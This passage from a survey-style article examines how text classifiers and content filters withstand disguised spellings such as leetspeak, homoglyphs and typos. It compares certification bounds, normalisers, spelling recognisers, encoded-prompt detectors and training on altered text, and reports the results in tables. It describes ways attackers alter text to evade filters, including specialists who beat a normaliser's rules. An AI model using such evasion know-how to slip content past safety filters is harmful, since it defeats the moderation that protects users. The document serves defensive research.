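Both systems also need a lot of computation, because they ran the model 5,000 times per text. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a check that needs only one run after the system has chosen its answer. In a test on images, it approved 56.11% of them, compared with 70.06% for a full certificate. The check limits how often, on average, it approves an answer that an alteration has changed, but it doesn't guarantee each individual answer. The limit also depends on the original inputs resembling a calibration sample, which is doubtful for a content filter because a person who disguises a post also chooses what the post is about.

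### Bounds from the network's weights

Other methods calculate a bound from the network itself. Huang and colleagues' 2019 method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take under any allowed substitution. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no allowed substitution can change the answer. The ranges are often too wide because they combine extremes that no single variant of the text produces.

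LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues from 2025, bounds how much one edit can change the model's scores. Let g be the gap between the winning label's score and another label's, and suppose one edit can never change g by more than G. The answer is then safe against that label for

r = ⌊ g / G ⌋

edits, and the certificate is the smallest such r over all the other labels. To find G, the researchers multiply the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a difference in its input. Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, so they measure differences inside the network with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors.

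An ordinary network has a very large G. On sentences from film reviews, a model with standard training was 87.2% accurate on unaltered text, but its G was 129 and the method certified nothing. Building the network so that G could not exceed 1 allowed certificates but reduced that accuracy to 66.6%.

They applied the search, the exhaustive check and the certificate to the same small character-level networks, each with a single convolutional layer. These are the results for two datasets, in percent.

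| | AG News, one edit | AG News, two edits | Fake-News, one edit | Fake-News, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.80 | 74.80 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| Accuracy under search (Charmer) | 62.20 | 46.47 | 92.00 | 79.33 |
| Exact worst case | 62.07 | Too slow | 92.00 | Too slow |
| Certified accuracy (LipsLev) | 38.80 | 13.93 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

On AG News, one well-chosen edit lowered the network's accuracy by almost 13 points. With two edits, the true worst-case accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%. It is probably nearer the upper figure, because the search came within 0.13 points of the exact answer at one edit, though a search that chooses one edit at a time may miss some damaging pairs. The bounds for Fake-News are much closer together, but they come from only 50 articles.

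Longer texts were also easier to certify within AG News. Items certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest.

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per AG News item, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds. A version of the 2019 method extended to insertions and deletions took 32 seconds and certified only 29.10% at one edit. LipsLev's main limitation is that it doesn't apply to transformers in its present form, because they have no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a difference between inputs. Random deletion works with any classifier, because its proof uses only the classifier's answers.

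### Why edit distance fits obfuscation badly

All these character-level certificates cover only texts within a few edits of the original, but a readable disguise can require many edits. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety test for Polish, includes altered texts that differ from the originals by 54.2 edits on average, mainly because one type of alteration replaces every Polish accented letter with a plain Latin one. The two versions were still 97.6% similar by a language model's measure of meaning. A certificate for six edits does not cover such a text, even though the main change follows one simple rule.

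The opposite problem is that one edit can change the correct answer, as when "not worth seeing" becomes "now worth seeing". *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) notes that edit distance ignores meaning, although it suits look-alike changes such as "ca||" for "call". The same problem arises easily when each edit replaces a whole word. Huang and colleagues observe that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". A sentiment classifier certified as robust to any one-word edit of "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label will be wrong.

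If two texts with different correct labels are D edits apart, a classifier that labels both correctly must have a radius below D on each. Perfect worst-case accuracy is therefore impossible once k is large enough to connect such texts. A large certified radius may also mean that a word that should change the model's prediction does not.

A tester can instead limit the allowed changes to one type of substitution. Allowing only neighbouring keys cut the largest number of one-edit variants of an AG News item from 85,686 to 722. With a table of look-alikes, a tester can try each of the 729 spellings of "school" counted earlier in a message. This takes fewer runs than a vote over 5,000 copies and gives an exact answer however many letters change. However, three such words in one message have about 387 million combinations, and the result covers only the substitutes in the table.

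## Can the spelling be repaired before the model reads it?

A developer can leave the model unchanged and put a repair program r in front of it, so that the system computes f(r(x′)) instead of f(x′). One repair program can serve many models, and each can train on clean text alone. The program should turn altered text back into the original and leave clean text as it is. These aims conflict because an unusual string may be a disguised word, but it may also be a name, a part number or a word from another language.

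### Unicode normalisation and look-alike tables

Unicode often has several ways to store what is arguably the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, and each replaces such variants with one fixed choice. One of them, NFC, merges only sequences that should always look the same, such as the single character Ç and a C followed by a separate cedilla. NFKC also merges characters that differ in style. It splits the joined character ﬁ into f and i, and a table in *Stringalign* (2026) shows it turning the ornamental letter 𝔗 into T. NFKC can therefore restore "𝔰𝔠𝔥𝔬𝔬𝔩" to "school".

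Unicode normalization does nothing for "imp0rt@nt", because none of its four forms changes ASCII characters, the unaccented letters, digits and symbols on an ordinary English keyboard. It also leaves a Cyrillic о unchanged, since Unicode treats that as a different letter from the Latin o. It can damage clean text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25, so the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly. Where normalization suits the text, it helps and takes almost no work. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports that consistent use of NFKC raised a grammatical parser's score by 0.29 points, to 87.38.

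The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) comes with a table of homoglyphs, or characters that look alike. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 entries, including one that maps Cyrillic а to Latin a. The table is meant for detecting look-alike strings. A program uses it to convert two strings, then checks whether the results match. Using the table to rewrite all text would turn Russian words into a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters.

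A safer rule is to convert only words that mix alphabets. This repairs "schоol" with one Cyrillic о, but it misses words written entirely in look-alikes. The Russian word сор, "rubbish", looks the same as the English "cop", and only the surrounding text shows which one the writer meant.

### Ambiguous symbols and the Adversarial Text Normalizer

Reversing leetspeak is harder because one symbol can stand for several letters. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a table in which "1" replaces both "i" and "l". "Million" then becomes "m11110n", which has 2⁴ = 16 possible readings of its four 1s. Only one is an English word, so a dictionary lookup is enough to find it. But "f1at" could be "flat" or "fiat", and a "1" may be the number one. In "b4" ("before"), the "4" stands for a sound, so a table that changes "4" to "a" produces "ba".

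Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer largely avoids such guesses. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) present it as a set of string rules that need no training. It removes punctuation from inside words, joins runs of single letters, converts decorative and look-alike Unicode characters, and restores listed words whose middle letters have been replaced with asterisks. They tested it with five hate-speech classifiers already trained on difficult examples. The table gives the classifiers' average score.

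| Alteration | Without the normaliser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The rules undo the first three alterations almost completely, because ordinary English rarely contains those characters. Spaces and punctuation are harder, since clean text is full of them. The paper says the program covers replacements with similar-looking keyboard characters, but the program leaves the paper's own example, "Th!s is @ugmented tex7", unchanged. Scores on clean text fell very little. The largest loss was about 0.6 points, for one model on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

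Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write texts that would get past the program, and let them read its code during the second half of the session. On these 98 texts, the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the specialists had used typos and keyboard symbols, which the rules don't repair. A fixed set of rules evidently works best against people who don't know what it contains.

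### Spelling correction and word recognition

A spelling corrector looks for dictionary words within a small edit distance and picks the most likely one. It can easily turn "schol" into "school", but it will miss "form" written for "from" unless it also uses the context. It may also change a correct name that its dictionary lacks. In Belinkov and Bisk's translation test, correction helped in German but not in Czech.

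Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a small neural network to correct misspellings before another model reads the text. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, and it uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. The researchers trained it on film reviews in which they had altered the words by rule.

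The network knows only 10,000 words, so it often answers "unknown". They tried three ways of handling those cases:

- **Pass-through:** keep the word as the writer spelled it.
- **Background:** ask a second network, which knows about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.
- **Neutral:** replace the word with "a", which carries no sentiment.

The attack targeted classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. It could swap, drop, add or replace one inner letter in any word of four or more letters, apart from very common words. It tried every allowed change until the classifier gave a wrong answer. To make two changes, it kept the most promising first change and searched for a second. Human readers judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their original sentiment.

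The table shows BERT's results in percent. Word errors are the share of words that the repair step got wrong when nearly every longer word contained a random misspelling.

| System | Clean text | One chosen change | Two chosen changes | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | |
| BERT trained on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
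| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 6.9 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.6 |

The best recogniser raised accuracy on attacked text from 45.8% to 75.0% but lowered it by two points on clean text. Swapping a word's inner letters had no effect on the recogniser because it ignores their order. Training BERT on successful attacks barely helped, since an attacker could target words that the training had not covered.

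A classifier that read only characters did worse than BERT. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 32.6% after one change, and the neutral recogniser raised it to 55.2%. A word-level classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a word-level model receives the same unknown symbol for most misspellings of "beautiful", while a character-level model receives a different input for each one, which gives an attacker many more chances to find one that works.

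### Sensitivity

The same reasoning applies to the repair step. Suppose that an attacker can misspell a word in 100 ways. If the recogniser turns them into 30 different outputs, the attacker can test 30 different inputs on the classifier, but if it turns them into 10, there are only 10 to test. Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity. For a sentence s with altered versions s′₁ … s′ₙ, a recogniser W and a function V that converts text into the classifier's input units,

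sensitivity = E[ number of different values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) / n ]

Sensitivity was estimated by picking one word in each sentence and trying all its allowed misspellings. For classifiers that read characters or subwords, it was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background network and 11.3% with the neutral word.

This explains why better recognition did not always give more robustness. Pass-through and neutral made almost the same number of word errors, but neutral was seven points more robust against one change. When the recogniser fails, pass-through gives the classifier the attacker's exact spelling, while neutral always gives it "a". The background network made the fewest errors, 6.9%, but its wrong guesses varied with the misspelling, so an attacker could search for a harmful one. It was only two points less robust than neutral, so the comparison between pass-through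 and neutral is stronger evidence.

### Giving similar words the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) took low sensitivity further. Its method groups words that share a possible typo and gives each group one code, rather than trying to recover the original word. The classifier trains on these codes. For instance, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If they share a code, "aut" can have it too, and the attacker gains nothing by writing it.

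The cost is that the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "aunt". Jones and colleagues describe this as a conflict between stability, where all misspellings of a sentence get the same code, and fidelity, where different sentences get different codes. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable and useless. Their compromise starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as this improves

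Φ = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

with γ = 0.3. Both terms give more weight to frequent words. Merging a common word with a rare one such as "abet" therefore costs little, while merging two common words costs a lot. A typo that several words share gets the code of the most frequent one.

Each sentence has so few possible codes that a program can test them all and find the exact worst case. The attack could change one inner letter in every word, so even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all variants shared one code. The table shows averages over six language-understanding tasks.

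| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | At most 6.6 |
| BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2 | At most 35.3 |
| Codes chosen only for stability | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Codes balancing stability and fidelity | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The first two attack figures come from a limited search. The codes lower the score on clean text by 10 points, though the loss depends on how much the task needs exact words. It was 4 points for recognising paraphrases but more than 15 for one task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The guarantee covers only one edit per word, with the first and last letters unchanged, so it doesn't cover "Imp0rt@nt", which has two edits.

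*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), a later system, is designed to keep the stability while losing less detail. For each word, it lists the dictionary words within one edit, always fewer than 100 out of 100,000. A small network then chooses among them using the word itself and its two neighbours. The short list limits what an attacker can produce, and the narrow context stops one misspelling from affecting distant words.

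They measured fidelity as the share of output words that match the original, and robustness as how close the altered versions of a sentence come to all producing the same output. *FiRo* scored 0.910 on fidelity and 0.962 on robustness, while the codes of Jones and colleagues scored 0.678 and 0.931. In one example, the codes turned "Alex Trebek, host of" into "alex think, heart of" and "Los" into "less". The fidelity score is somewhat unfair to the codes, because a classifier trained on them can learn that "heart" sometimes means "host".

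In tests with BERT, *FiRo* gave higher accuracy than Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser at every level of attack, and unlike the codes it did well on clean text. The codes did better when the attacker had full access to the system and could alter many words. *FiRo* had more trouble with human typos. On 53,154 corrections from software projects, 51% of the changes it made were right, and it made 46% of the changes needed. Nguyen and Chen list "b4" and "R34D1NG" among the spellings it can't handle.

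### Detecting altered text first

A system can also check whether each text looks altered, and might then send only the suspicious ones to a slower repair program or a human reviewer. Subword tokenizers cut unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so Zychlinski and Kainan divide the number of characters by the number of tokens and flag a text if the result is below a threshold of about 2.7 to 2.9. A 613-character extract from a famous speech takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When every letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the extract takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

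The test covered about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With four tokenizers, the filter was wrong on 0.1% to 0.3% of all texts, and on 0.2% to 0.6% when the test contained only ordinary and leetspeak prompts. The paper gives no separate false alarm rate, but its figures allow an estimate. With each tokenizer, accuracy was the same whether the ordinary prompts were tested alongside leetspeak or any of three other encodings. These tests share only the ordinary prompts, so nearly all the errors were probably false alarms, which would mean the filter flagged 0.4% to 1.2% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is in leetspeak, a false alarm rate of 0.8% gives about eight false alarms for each leetspeak prompt correctly flagged.

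The test also favours the filter, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts and encoded every prompt in full. One disguised word hardly changes the average number of characters per token. If "imp0rt@nt" takes five tokens instead of one in a message of 450 characters and 100 tokens, the average falls from 4.5 to 4.3. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking five tokens at a time and show an example where this works, but they give no error rates. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token even in standard spelling, so the method needs a second tokenizer to recognise them. A byte-level or character-level model would also need a subword tokenizer just for this check.

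### Large language models as normalisers

A large language model can use much more context than any of these programs. Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, tested four of them on informal writing, mostly from social media, in 17 languages and language mixtures. The score is the error reduction rate,

(A − L) / (1 − L)

where A is the share of words that are right after repair and L is the share that would be right if nobody changed anything. A negative score means that the repair did more harm than good.

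| Method | Average, 17 sets | English |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent replacement in the training data | 38.3% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuned ByT5 | 53.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o with a detector and a lookup table | 53.5% | 69.4% |

On their own, the language models averaged only 32% to 49%. With the detector and the table, GPT-4o matched a much smaller byte-level model, and in English neither did much better than a simple list of replacements. GPT-4o did far better than the byte-level model in Thai (44% against 7%), where each character takes three bytes.

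Newer models may do better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports accuracy generally above 97% for modernising the spelling of early printed English, with a best score of 97.98%. However, accuracy can make a normaliser look better than it is when most words need no change. In *MultiLexNorm++*, only 6.9% of the English words needed changing, so GPT-4o's error reduction of 69% corresponds to an accuracy of about 98%.

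Cost depends mainly on how much text the large model has to process. The detector of Buaphet and colleagues cut that text from 77.8 million tokens to 3.7 million. The whole test cost about $9.30, and at the same prices would have cost nearly $200 without the detector. They didn't measure delay. Meta's string rules handle about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor, or 13 milliseconds each. A language model has to write out its corrections one token at a time before the next model can start.

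If the main model is a large language model, a separate repair step may add little. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found units inside such models that help to correct typos, some using nearby words and others the wider context. However, *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models restored many look-alike characters but failed to recognise some that people can read easily.

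### Names, dialects and mixed languages

Repair does the most harm to correct words that are rare in the recogniser's training data. When Pruthi and colleagues tested their recogniser on paraphrase detection, the neutral version lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelled names. Replacing a word with the neutral word "a" is safe in a film review, where few words carry the sentiment, but two sentences about different people may become identical without the names. The pass-through version kept accuracy at 89%. It also did slightly better against one chosen change (84.5% versus 82.5%), but the test had only 200 examples, so that difference could be chance.

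Text that mixes languages causes similar errors. An English corrector may change the French "enfant" to "infant", which is one edit away. A normaliser with suitable training examples can avoid much of this. The fine-tuned ByT5 had an error reduction of 65% on mixed Indonesian and English and 58% on mixed Turkish and German, both above its average. On Korean, however, both ByT5 and GPT-4o had a negative error reduction, so it would have been better to leave the text unrepaired.

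Dialect spelling may not need repair, because it may be exactly what the writer intended. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) converted Greek dialect proverbs into standard Greek. Native speakers chose among four standardised versions and preferred the one from GPT-4o combined with hand-written rules about 90% of the time, but this does not show whether they would prefer it to the original dialect. A spam filter can usually do without the dialect forms, since it returns only a label. Nguyen and Chen argue that losing such information can greatly affect performance on tasks that depend on exact wording, such as translation and summarisation.

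## Should altered spellings be kept out of the training data?

A repair step lets a developer train the main model on clean text alone. The alternative is to add altered spellings to the training text, and whether that is wise depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to test how a model handles unfamiliar spellings has to keep them out, because otherwise a correct answer may only show that the model has learned those spellings. A company that runs a content filter wants it to catch "sch0ol", whether or not the model saw that spelling in training. A team with both aims needs at least two models, one trained with the altered spellings and one without.

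### The case for keeping them out

Keeping altered spellings out of the training data can show which part of a system makes it robust. In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) replaced BERT's tokenizer and embedding table with a network that reads letters, and left the rest of BERT unchanged. At each letter, the network predicts whether a subword ends there, and if so it produces a vector that imitates BERT's vector for that subword. Jezabek and Singh then attacked a film-review classifier with a search that could misspell up to ten informative words per review, with one edit per word and up to four tries at each. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 reviews.

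| System | Clean text | Attack on letters | Attack on letters and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| BERT fine-tuned with altered text | 88.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Letter reader, clean text only | 86.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Letter reader, altered letters in training | 87.2 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| Letter reader, altered letters and spaces in training | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |

When trained on clean text alone, the character-level model did no better than ordinary BERT. Its gain of 14 to 18 points against the attack on letters came from adding altered spellings to its training data. Without the clean-only version, readers might have attributed that gain to character-level input. That input still mattered, because adding altered text to ordinary BERT's fine-tuning didn't help. The character-level model was trained on only 64,000 sentences to imitate a subword model, so these results are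 weak evidence about a byte-level model trained from scratch.

This argument applies to experiments, because a deployed filter doesn't have to produce informative results. Even in an experiment, a researcher can usually exclude a spelling only from the fine-tuning data, because the data used in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) may already contain it.

Another argument for excluding altered spellings is that no training set can cover them all, and a model may learn patterns specific to the program that generated its examples. The character-level model trained on altered letters scored only 60.2%, barely above BERT, when the attack could also add and remove spaces. Adding altered spaces to the training text raised that score to 69.0% but lowered the model's score against the letter-only attack by 3.8 points.

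Larger models have shown more transfer to kinds of altered spelling they weren't trained on. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) gave five subword models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters a short extra round of training on about 64 million tokens of web text. Half of the documents stayed clean. In the others, a random share of the words had a letter inserted, deleted, replaced or moved. They then tested the models on news items in which about half of the words were altered. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3 8B, rose from 78.5% to 82.1% on the kinds of change it had trained on. It rose almost as much, from 78.2% to 81.3%, on three kinds it had not trained on (a hyphen inside a word, a stray capital and a masked letter). With real misspellings from a published list, accuracy rose in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task, by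 up to 4.3 points. Neither the training nor the tests used digits or symbols to stand for letters, so these results are weak evidence about spellings such as "imp0rt@nt".

Training on altered text can also worsen performance on clean text. Kojima and colleagues compared several ways of giving Llama 3 the extra training. These are its percentage scores on the news items.

| Extra training | Clean | Kinds in training | New kinds | Real misspellings |
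|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary training on clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary training on altered text | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| The same, without predicting altered words | 63.3 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Kojima and colleagues' method | 83.8 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

There were four possible topics, so a score of 4.3% means the model had mostly stopped giving any of the permitted answers. But ordinary training on clean text also lowered the score by 14 points, which Kojima and colleagues attribute to instability from small batches of data. The table therefore probably exaggerates the danger of altered text. The smallest model, GPT2-XL, scored about the same after ordinary training on altered text (52.5%) as on clean text (54.1%).

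Their own method avoids the damage with two changes. The model never has to predict an altered word, so it doesn't learn to write misspellings. For every other word, it has to reproduce the predictions that the original model makes from the clean version of the same text. With P₀ for the original model and P for the one in training, the loss is

L = − Σⱼ Σᵥ P₀(v | clean text before j) · log P(v | altered text before j)

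averaged over the training text, where j runs over the tokens of unaltered words and v over the vocabulary. Lowering L pushes the model to continue a misspelled sentence as it would have continued the correct one.

Models need to be tested on real tasks as well as for their loss on clean text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noise such as wrongly decoded text. The noise raised a model's prediction loss by much less than its share of the data, but it could still hurt performance on later tasks.

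Training on disguised examples may also teach a content filter to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. Suppose that every disguised comment in the training data is abusive, but that in use, 5% of comments are abusive, a fifth of those are disguised, and 2% of harmless comments contain playful spellings. Disguised abuse then makes up 1% of all comments and harmless odd spelling 1.9%. If a filter flagged every odd spelling, about two thirds of the comments it flagged would be harmless. A model that has learned to read "h4m" as "ham" may also misread a product code as a word.

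The remedy is to disguise harmless text as well. The Korean dataset KOTOX, from *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, contains pairs of toxic and neutral sentences disguised by the same rules, so a model can't predict the label from the disguise. Training data should also include harmless examples that contain product codes and names.

The last argument for excluding altered spellings is that a separate program can correct them before the text reaches the model. Peters and Martins tested this on translation, using COMET scores. When at least half of the words in an English text contained a generated error, a neural spelling corrector raised the score of a small system, OPUS, by more than 40 points on translation into French. It lowered scores on clean text by at most 0.11 points. On real Reddit posts, however, the same corrector lowered OPUS's score from 77.5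 to 76.4, while fine-tuning OPUS on such posts raised it to 79.4. With a larger system, Tower, correction improved 29% of the translations and made 35% worse. Fine-tuning also adapted OPUS to Reddit's vocabulary and style, so its advantage over correction doesn't come only from better handling of misspellings.

### The case for putting them in

Real users misspell words. According to *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), more than 40% of 500 inputs from real users contained at least one of three kinds of noise. Figures per word look much smaller, such as the 2.18% of misspelled English words in the Reddit posts mentioned earlier, or the 6.9% that needed correction in the mostly Twitter posts that Peters and Martins also used. If errors fall independently, the share of 20-word messages with at least one is

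1 − (1 − 0.0218)²⁰ = 36%

for the Reddit rate and 76% for the Twitter rate. Real errors cluster in the messages of careless writers, so the true shares are probably lower.

One reply is that current models cope with ordinary misspellings without special training. As described earlier, NLLB and Tower withstood generated errors far better than OPUS, although neither used training designed for robustness. Peters and Martins found a similar pattern on real posts. They translated each English Twitter post into German twice, once as written and once after people had corrected it, and estimated the quality of both translations. The original spelling lowered the estimated quality by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5, whose training is not public.

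That doesn't necessarily show that clean training works. Kojima and colleagues suspect that large models learn to connect typos with the correct words because web text contains both. If so, the developers included altered spellings unintentionally. Neither study trained the same model with the misspellings removed, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effect of size. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* put typos in up to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, but even they lost some.

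Including deliberately disguised text in the training data can bring very large gains. KOTOX starts from 2,294 pairs of Korean sentences and disguises each pair three times, with two, three or four rules at once. The rules respell words by sound, swap in similar-looking characters or other scripts, move syllables and spaces, and add symbols. The table gives F1 scores for three classifiers after fine-tuning. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls with both missed toxic sentences and false alarms.

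| Classifier | Test sentences | Plain training | Disguised training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Plain | 95.1 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| XLM-R | Disguised | 53.7 | 89.6 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| RoBERTa | Disguised | 70.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| HateBERT | Plain | 76.7 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| HateBERT | Disguised | 65.9 | 71.7 | 71.3 |

Before fine-tuning, XLM-R scored 79.3 on plain sentences and 56.8 on disguised ones. Fine-tuning on plain sentences raised the first score by 16 points and lowered the second by 3. Fine-tuning with disguised sentences raised both, and none of the three classifiers did worse on plain text as a result. The small gains on plain text may come from the variety of having each sentence in three versions.

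The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so these gains are for families the classifiers had seen. The paper also includes a test on 144 disguised reviews that people had posted online. The models had to restore the standard spelling, and were scored by how many short strings of letters their output shared with the correct text. Compared with giving the models five examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on KOTOX had the following effect.

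| Model | Generated disguises | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4 → 36.3 | 14.1 → 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 14.4 → 34.4 | 8.2 → 29.4 |
| Bllossom | 21.1 → 40.0 | 20.9 → 30.6 |

Two of the three models gained about half as much on real reviews as on generated disguises. Even the gains on real reviews may be overstated, because the rules for generating disguises came from reviews on some of the same websites. The models also remained far below the three Korean speakers, who averaged 82.1 on the generated disguises.

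Another argument for including altered spellings is that filters strict enough to remove them also remove some people's ordinary writing. Many web-text filters follow rules, and *AboutMe* (2024) describes some that discard documents with unusual frequencies of symbols or common English words. Others score a page by its resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that this choice can work against particular dialects and groups. A learner's essay or a dialect poem can fail either kind of test because of its nonstandard spelling, as a disguised insult can.

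In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how filtering affects African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than mainstream white American English. A simpler tool, the banned-word list used to build the web collection C4, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. The 37% is only a rough guide to the loss of real writing, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Speakers of the variety found its features in fewer than half of the labelled documents they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

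Defenders of exclusion can answer that this objection applies only to crude filters. A developer could remove only strings such as "d0ctor", which the leak scan described earlier would find, and leave dialect in the data. If a crude filter has already removed some writers' text, adding random typos to the training data doesn't restore it.

Training on random typos does seem to help models read dialect, though. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) further trained Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or with random letter changes. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal states, using only standard language, and tested them on dialects in tasks such as identifying what a user wants from a digital assistant.

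| Accuracy (%) | No further training | Clean text | Random letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Average of three German dialects | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Swiss German alone | 53.0 | 51.9 | 60.0 |

About four of the ten points gained on dialects came from training on more German text of any kind. For Swiss German, only the altered text helped. Random letter changes gave the best dialect score in six of nine combinations of language and task, but clean text did slightly better at finding names in Arabic (54.0 against 52.7). *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (2025) lists several earlier studies in which the same technique helped with dialects and closely related languages. Real communities use these spellings, and the random changes weren't designed to imitate them, so the gains are fairly good evidence of transfer.

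It is also hard to verify that altered spellings have been excluded. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) argues that some noise always survives curation, and that stricter filtering removes rare knowledge along with the noise.

Developers now use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them, which may weaken this argument. *From Data to Device* (2026) used a model to turn 84 billion tokens of German web text into 73 billion tokens of textbook passages and blog posts, probably losing colloquial material. Such text should contain far fewer misspellings than the original pages, so a researcher could use it to test the effect of excluding them on a large scale. But it has drawbacks for a deployed model. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) mixes rewritten and original text in equal parts so that the model can still understand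 typos. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that models trained on rewritten text alone did worse than those also trained on original web text.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

For a deployed model, much of this argument comes down to arithmetic. Let p be the share of inputs that contain altered spellings, c the accuracy lost on clean inputs by including such spellings in training, and g the accuracy gained on altered inputs. The overall change in accuracy is

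p · g − (1 − p) · c

which is positive when

p > c / (c + g)

With c = 0.7 points and g = 10 points, the break-even share is 0.7 / 10.7, or 6.5%. Above that share of altered inputs, including altered spellings in the training data improves the average score. These values are close to what Karpukhin and colleagues measured in German when 39% of the words were misspelled. When only 10% of the words were misspelled, the gain fell to 3.4 points, which raises the break-even share to about 17%. A developer should therefore measure g on text that is altered about as heavily as real input.

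The rule's results vary widely by task. This table applies it to ordinary BERT and to Jezabek and Singh's letter reader trained on altered letters and spaces, using their results for the attack that alters both.

| Task | Clean loss (points) | Gain under attack (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, two labels | 1.2 | 10.4 | 10% |
| Single sentences from film reviews, two labels | 5.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
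| The same sentences, five labels | 4.6 | 8.2 | 36% |
| Yelp reviews, two labels | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0% |
| Yelp reviews, five labels | 1.8 | 16.0 | 10% |

Each test had 500 texts, so a loss of 1.2 points on clean text is six reviews and could easily be chance. The gains were measured on texts altered by a search program, and few real messages have been altered that way. For ordinary typos, the gain g would probably be smaller and the break-even share higher.

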